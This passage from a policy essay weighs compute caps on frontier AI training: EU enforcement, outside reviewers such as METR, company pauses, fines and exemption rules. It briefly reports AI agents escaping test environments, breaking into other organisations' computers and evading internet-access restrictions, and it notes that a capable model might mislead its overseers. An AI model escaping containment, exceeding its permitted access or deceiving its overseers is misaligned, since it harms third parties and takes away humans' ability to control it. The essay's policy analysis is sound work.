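The Commission has used these powers cautiously. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect the Commission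 to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' answers. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules.

These cases also exposed a limit to the law, which some lawyers think covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said they would apply if a model got out and affected the European market. The companies may challenge that reading in court. A training cap would have to apply earlier, before the model existed. The nearest European equivalent is the duty to notify the Commission of a model that will exceed 10^25 FLOP, but this does not stop the training run.

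Another difficulty is that most AI chips are in American data centres, where European officials have no right of entry. They can threaten to keep a model off the European market, which is a serious threat to a company that wants to sell it there but a much weaker one to a company that wants it mainly for its own research.

### Outside reviewers and the White House Accord

The United States relies on voluntary commitments. The White House Accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Those terms would help outsiders examine a company, but they do not limit its training runs. Amodei notes that the accord also recommends steps similar to Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators inside the company.

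METR's recent work at Anthropic is a useful test of how much such outsiders can establish. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined data on training and compute, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. They learned when three unreleased models had finished training. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they were also confident that Anthropic's faster progress did not come from faster growth in training compute. An inspector with similar access could probably tell whether a declared run had stayed under a cap.

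The public cannot check METR's reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

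His second reason is fair, and a compute limit could accommodate it. An inspector needs to publish only whether each run complied, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions. But an inspector also needs rights that the company cannot withdraw. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it did not remove anything. METR expects different terms in future. thezvi thinks that even the embedded evaluators get less access than Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because both companies want to protect their intellectual property.

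Independence matters even more if a step depends on a condition instead of a date. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If crossing such a threshold triggered a tighter cap, the company would have a strong incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed it.

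### The companies' own pauses

Three pauses in 2026 give some idea of what a company loses in a halt and whether outsiders would believe the halt was real. The first came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, the company announced a broader pause that covered training and some uses of its most capable models.

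In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

These decisions show that a developer can stop large runs at short notice, which weakens any claim that a sudden freeze is technically impossible. How much a pause sets a developer back is harder to judge. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up half its lead.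 In its October filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that such pauses could hold back revenue and help competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

Investors did not seem alarmed. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay appeared, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. The post also notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic kept releasing products. A pause in training has little immediate effect on sales while existing models stay available, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a cap that lasts for years.

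Outsiders could confirm very little about any of the pauses. They could read the announcements and see which products the companies released, but not when Anthropic had originally planned to start pretraining or whether its chips stood idle. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one set of models and moved on to post-training, as it might have done anyway. METR's dates are consistent with that, since the last of the three unreleased models finished training in September or October. METR could not have checked whether pretraining stayed on hold in November, because its visit ended in October.

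The best reason to believe Anthropic is the filing, because a company that misleads investors in one risks legal action. For this reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. Another commenter expected that an employee would expose the pause if it were fake. Both arguments count against a deliberate lie, but not against the possibility that the company merely described its normal timetable as a sacrifice.

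Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next one is even harder to check. Safety research is exempt, and the same experiment can often serve both safety research and the development of the next model. An outsider would need a record of every task the new model performed in those two weeks and the authority to decide which counted as safety work. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Anthropic has not announced that anyone will do so.

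### Would the penalties deter anyone?

A fine deters a company if the expected cost of being caught exceeds the gain from breaking the limit. Let p be the probability that the company has to pay, f the fine as a share of yearly revenue, and G the gain as a share of yearly revenue. The company complies if:

p × f > G

Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The maximum European fine, 3% of annual revenue, would be about $2 billion. As an illustration, if an illegal run gave the company a six-month lead and raised its revenue by a tenth during that time, it would gain 5% of a year's revenue, or $3.4 billion. The fine would then fail to deter the company even if it was certain to pay.

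The EU also has a higher tier of fines, up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, for companies that offer AI systems for making non-consensual sexual images, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026). In the example, a 7% fine would be enough if the chance of having to pay it were above 71%. The fine would have to be 10% of turnover if the chance were 50%, and 50% of turnover if the chance were 10%. Penalties would therefore have to rise as the cap fell and illegal runs became harder to find.

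A fine may be the wrong penalty for a company as rich as Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand when it filed and has committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Losing access to chips for a year would probably hurt it more than any fine now available. A regulator could also cut power to a monitored site before a training run finished. A fine comes after an investigation and an appeal, by which time the company may have used the model to build a better one.

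American regulators may not get such powers. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, first reported by Politico, that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A company could exceed a training cap many times over without meeting that test, because a cap is meant to apply before anyone can prove such a risk.

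Penalties between countries are the least developed part of all these plans. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors find a violation. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not penalise the United States or Russia for missing their deadlines. Barnett thinks an AI agreement might need the threat of military force in extreme cases, and expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would carry out that threat. That is plausible for a secret project that both great powers feared, but much less plausible if the violator is one of those nuclear-armed powers.

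## Which exemptions would a training limit need, and what would they cost?

A training limit would need few exemptions. Developers may sometimes need extra time to install monitoring equipment, and there is a reasonable case for letting narrow models, such as those that read medical scans, exceed the cap slightly. Exempting a large general-purpose run would weaken the limit far more, because a single run can produce the kind of model that years of cuts were meant to prevent.

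### What a developer could plead

A developer can almost always meet a training cap by training a smaller model, whereas a factory may be unable to meet an emission limit because nobody sells the equipment it needs. A developer that calls the cap infeasible usually means that the smaller model would earn too little or that the public would lose something valuable.

Frontier companies could lose a lot of money under a cap. MIRI estimates that a run at its cap of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, so a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips could use only a few of them for any one run. But lawmakers would know this when they set the cap, and every frontier company would be in the same position. Exempting the ones that complained would put the others at a disadvantage.

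Lost benefits are a more serious reason for an exemption, because patients and other members of the public would bear the loss. IFP, a Washington think tank, says slower AI progress could delay benefits such as faster economic growth and new cures. MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". But any developer can say this about any large model, so it is an argument for a higher cap rather than an exemption. Three Berkeley professors who helped design a global pause on frontier training reply in Mint to the complaint that their plan would slow AI: "That, of course, is the point." An exemption makes sense only if a model offers a specific benefit without the general abilities that the cap is meant to prevent.

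Some developers may plead for an exemption on technical grounds, because they may not know exactly how much compute a run will use and MIRI admits that the rules for counting FLOP still contain ambiguities. But if the true total could be up to 30% above the developer's estimate, the developer can plan for about 77% of the cap and still comply. Officials can also remove some of the ambiguity. Scher and colleagues would count operations both as they are and converted to 16-bit arithmetic, then use the higher figure. The plea would deserve sympathy mainly if officials changed the counting rules during a run.

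A developer may also be unable to get a monitoring device that the law requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms inside the chip would take two to five years to develop if they had to resist secret tampering by a state. Fitting them to existing chips could take another year or two. If a law required such devices next year, no developer could comply.

Moving chips could also take longer than a law allows. Scher and colleagues would give owners 120 days to put every group of more than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. They think governments could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but that moving the chips could take longer because countries might have to build more monitored space. They also describe staggered deadlines, with ten days for sites with more than 100,000 chips and another thirty for those with more than 10,000.

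These developers need more time or another form of monitoring, not a larger training run. Officials could extend the deadline on condition that the chips either stay off or only serve existing models while inspectors watch. Scher and colleagues are just as strict with chip factories. If inspectors cannot yet track what a factory makes, it has to stop making AI chips until they can.

### Exemptions that researchers and companies have proposed

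Scher and colleagues list safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as activities that could exceed their cap under supervision. Their "carveouts" would in practice be discretionary exemptions, because the head of the technical body would decide which activities are safe, and the United States or China could veto the decision.

Most safety evaluations would not need an exemption, since testing a finished model involves no training. Evaluators might need one when they have to train a model to find out what it can do. For example, they might fine-tune an old model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and a thorough attempt could exceed the agreement's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Officials would learn what a thief could do with the model, but the evaluators would have made a more dangerous version that someone could steal.

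Exemptions for self-driving cars and medical technology are easier to justify. A model trained only on road footage or scans is unlikely to learn how to write code or plan a cyberattack. The cap could also prevent the training of useful scientific models like ESM3, a protein-design model that the company EvolutionaryScale says it trained in 2024 with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP. But exempting such models would carry a risk, because a model that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a harmful one.

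Another weakness is that "medical" describes what a developer plans to do with a model, not what the model can do. Developers often build medical assistants on general language models, and could describe almost any such model as medical. Some growers similarly used the Montreal Protocol's quarantine exemption to fumigate soil. Scher and colleagues close one loophole by having officials presume that any unauthorised run above the limits was aimed at superintelligence, so a developer caught training a large model could not claim afterwards that it was for hospitals.

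The "hardwired pause", which more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026, would exempt certain places rather than purposes. Two of the researchers explain in Nautilus that frontier training would stop for perhaps ten years. Factories would switch to inference-only chips, which can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones, and governments would phase out the old chips. The Mint article suggests that countries could also create internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for work they declared openly.

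Without such preserves, scientists would eventually have nothing to train on. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, an essay favouring a similar halt, acknowledges that people also use these chips for weather modelling, medical imaging and scientific computing. But the host country could seize a preserve and use its chips for a frontier run. Keeping the preserve small would reduce this danger without requiring anyone to judge each project. A preserve of 1,000 H100s, each performing 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, could complete only about 1.3×10^25 FLOP in a year, even if the chips did nothing else. By comparison, William Fithian, a co-author of the pause proposal, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months.

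Countries would not need the preserves immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that suitable inference-only chips are one to four years away, and warns that developers could easily adapt some of today's inference chips for training.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the largest exemption. Companies could not train above 10^24 FLOP, but one international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. With no competitors, the laboratory would have little reason to hurry. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that it start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and build stronger ones only after making these provably safe.

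A run above the cap might be safe in a careful laboratory and dangerous in a careless company. This weakens the objection that every country will want to do such runs if they are safe, and that an international staff will not make them safe if they are dangerous. But Miotti concedes that experts do not know how to demonstrate that a powerful model is safe, so MAGIC would have to wait indefinitely or go ahead without proof. It would also set the cap for everyone else, which would let it protect its own monopoly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil, does not mention the laboratory.

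Anthropic's 14-day wait also has an exemption, which according to Tech Trenches covers safety research and work on alignment and security. This is reasonable if new models are good at finding faults in themselves and in the company's defences. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious use of AI. Anthropic decides what qualifies, but a wrong decision would only let the company start using a finished model for capability research two weeks early.

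A similar exemption from a training cap would be much more dangerous, because a developer could train a larger model and call it safety research. Scher and colleagues also doubt that such research would succeed in time. They argue that the first human-level systems may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and that building more capable systems to solve it would add to the danger.

### How one exempt run can undo a cap

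Neither Scher and colleagues nor Miotti set a maximum size for an exempt run. An invented example shows why they should. Suppose that ten developers each do one run at a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and officials then let one of them use 5×10^26:

total before = 10 × 10^25 = 10^26 FLOP

total after = 9 × 10^25 + 5×10^26 = 5.9×10^26 FLOP

Total compute rises about sixfold, but the largest run becomes fifty times as big. Sulphur dioxide's harm depends mainly on total emissions, so officials could offset part of a similar exemption by cutting emissions at other plants. But even if the other nine developers stopped training completely, the largest run would still be fifty times the cap.

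If methods improve by a factor of g each year and the cap falls at the same rate, an exemption that allows 50 times the cap gives its holder the cap from ln(50) ÷ ln(g) years earlier. That is 3.6 years if g is 3, 2.2 years if g is 6 and 1.4 years if g is 16.

The difference from pollution is greatest if models become dangerous at some unknown amount of compute. Suppose that this point lies between 10^25 and 10^29 FLOP and is equally likely to fall within each tenfold range. Runs at the cap are then safe, and a hundred more of them would add no risk. The exempt run has a chance of log10(50) ÷ 4, or about 42%, of passing the danger point. (Grok 4 used 5×10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, but the exempt run would use better methods.)

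Size matters less than this argument implies. Mertens and colleagues found that developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute, so the largest run may not produce the most capable model. The number of runs also matters if each carries its own risk of an accident, or if a developer uses many small runs to find better methods. Still, a fiftyfold advantage would be hard for rivals to make up.

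### Could a developer secure a large exempt model?

A developer might reply that a powerful model does no harm if its owner guards it and restricts its use. Hausenloy and colleagues describe the security this would require. MAGIC would keep its systems off the internet, use biometric locks and patrols, and divide its scientists into separate groups. The scientists would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. It is a poor example, because Soviet spies inside the project passed on the design of the plutonium bomb.

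Hausenloy and colleagues admit that such secrecy could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. A network would allow more approaches but give thieves more laboratories to target.

Restricting the model's use would be harder. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that once dangerous systems exist, governments have to concentrate on inference, the running of finished models. Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be more invasive than their limits on training. Inspectors would have to know who was using the model and for what.

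The owner of an exempt model would also have to keep it out of AI research. *AI breakout time*, an online essay in favour of an enforceable pause, argues that even models that companies use only internally speed up the development of their successors. Other developers could train on the exempt model's outputs, so the owner would have to control those too. Published research could also weaken the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if outsiders learned methods for building safer, smaller models, they could use them to make the largest existing models much more capable.

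A recent case gives little reason for confidence. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it considered it too dangerous for the public. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access on the day Anthropic announced it. Using a model without permission is less serious than stealing a copy, and MAGIC would be better guarded than a company with customers. But MAGIC's staff would still have to read the model's answers to use it, and a sufficiently capable model might mislead them.

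Restrictions work much better for narrow models. A hospital needs only a diagnosis from a model that reads scans, so the owner can block every other kind of output. The owner also has less to guard if the model is useless for anything else.

### A narrow exemption clause

The clause below is an original sketch and does not come from any law or treaty draft. It allows slightly larger runs for narrow models and treats late monitoring equipment separately:

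| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who decides | An independent technical agency, within 90 days. If it does not answer, it has refused. Under a treaty, the main powers can each veto an exemption. |
| Burden of proof | The applicant must use results from runs under the cap to show that a larger run would bring a specific benefit, and that the model would have no dangerous general abilities. |
| Reasons that do not count | Cost, lost revenue and competition |
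| Size of each run | No more than three times the cap |
| Yearly total | No more than ten times the cap for all exempt runs together |
| Expiry | The exemption covers one run, which must start within six months. Permission to use the model lasts two years, and the agency can renew it after new tests. |
| Publication | The agency publishes the application, without trade secrets, and allows 60 days for comments. It later publishes its decision and the compute used. |
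| Matching cut | The developer gives up twice as much other training as the exempt run uses above the cap. An applicant that trains nothing else pays for the inspections. |
| Late equipment | The agency can extend a monitoring deadline once, by up to six months, if the developer ordered the equipment on time. The chips may not train models in the meantime. |

The limit on each run matters most. A run at three times the cap undoes one year of cuts if g is 3, about seven months if g is 6 and nearly five months if g is 16. This setback still matters, but it is much smaller than in the fiftyfold example. Both limits are multiples of the cap, so they shrink automatically as it falls.

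It is difficult to prove before training that a model will lack dangerous abilities. Tests on a smaller version are informative, but new abilities can appear as models grow. The agency should therefore test copies of the model during the run and have the power to stop it, as Scher and colleagues propose for monitored runs.

The matching cut is meant to discourage developers from applying for exemptions they could manage without. A fee alone would do this badly, because the richest companies would pay it. The cut cannot make up for a larger run, for the reason given above.

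Governments may object most strongly to the clause's lack of an exemption for military models. If a government asked for one and insisted on secrecy, its rivals would have to assume that the model was powerful and general, and would demand the same exemption. Without a military exemption, however, some governments may not sign.

### Two invented applications

A group of hospitals wants to train a model to find pancreatic tumours in scans. The cap is 10^24 FLOP and the hospitals ask for 2.5×10^24, which 1,000 H100s could perform in 72 days. The model they trained with 10^23 FLOP missed 20% of tumours, and the one they trained at the cap missed 14%. If each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the miss rate by another six percentage points, the larger model would miss about 12%. Out of every 10,000 patients with a tumour, it would find about 240 more than the model trained at the cap.

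The agency should probably approve this. The hospitals have identified a specific benefit and shown that more compute is likely to bring it. The run is within the size limit, and the model takes scans as input and outputs only the position of suspected tumours. But publication might change the decision. If a university replied that it had reached 12% with 10^24 FLOP by using cleaner data, the hospitals would not need the exemption.

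The hospitals should also be refused an exemption if they started from a large language model so that doctors could ask it questions. Their purpose would still be medical, but they would be making a general-purpose model more capable.

The second applicant is an AI company that spent about $3 billion on 100,000 H100s before the government announced a cap of 10^25 FLOP. It wants to train a general-purpose model with 3×10^26 FLOP. The company says that without this model, customers will leave, its yearly revenue will fall by $2 billion, and it may go bankrupt. It offers to pay any fee.

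The agency should refuse, even if every figure is correct. The run would be thirty times the cap, and lost revenue is not grounds for an exemption under the clause. The company can comply, since its chips could finish a legal run in about three days. It could spend the remaining chip time serving existing models or rent the chips to others. IFP recommends a similar shift if automated AI research becomes too dangerous, with companies moving computing power and staff into running models and developing applications.

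A company of this size can appeal to politicians who can overrule the agency or change the law, as American carmakers did in the 1970s. A government that expects this should prepare loans, or offer to buy surplus chips, before the cap takes effect. Either measure would cost public money and reward a company that may have gambled on a weak law, but officials will find it easier to refuse a larger training run if refusing does not mean closing the company.
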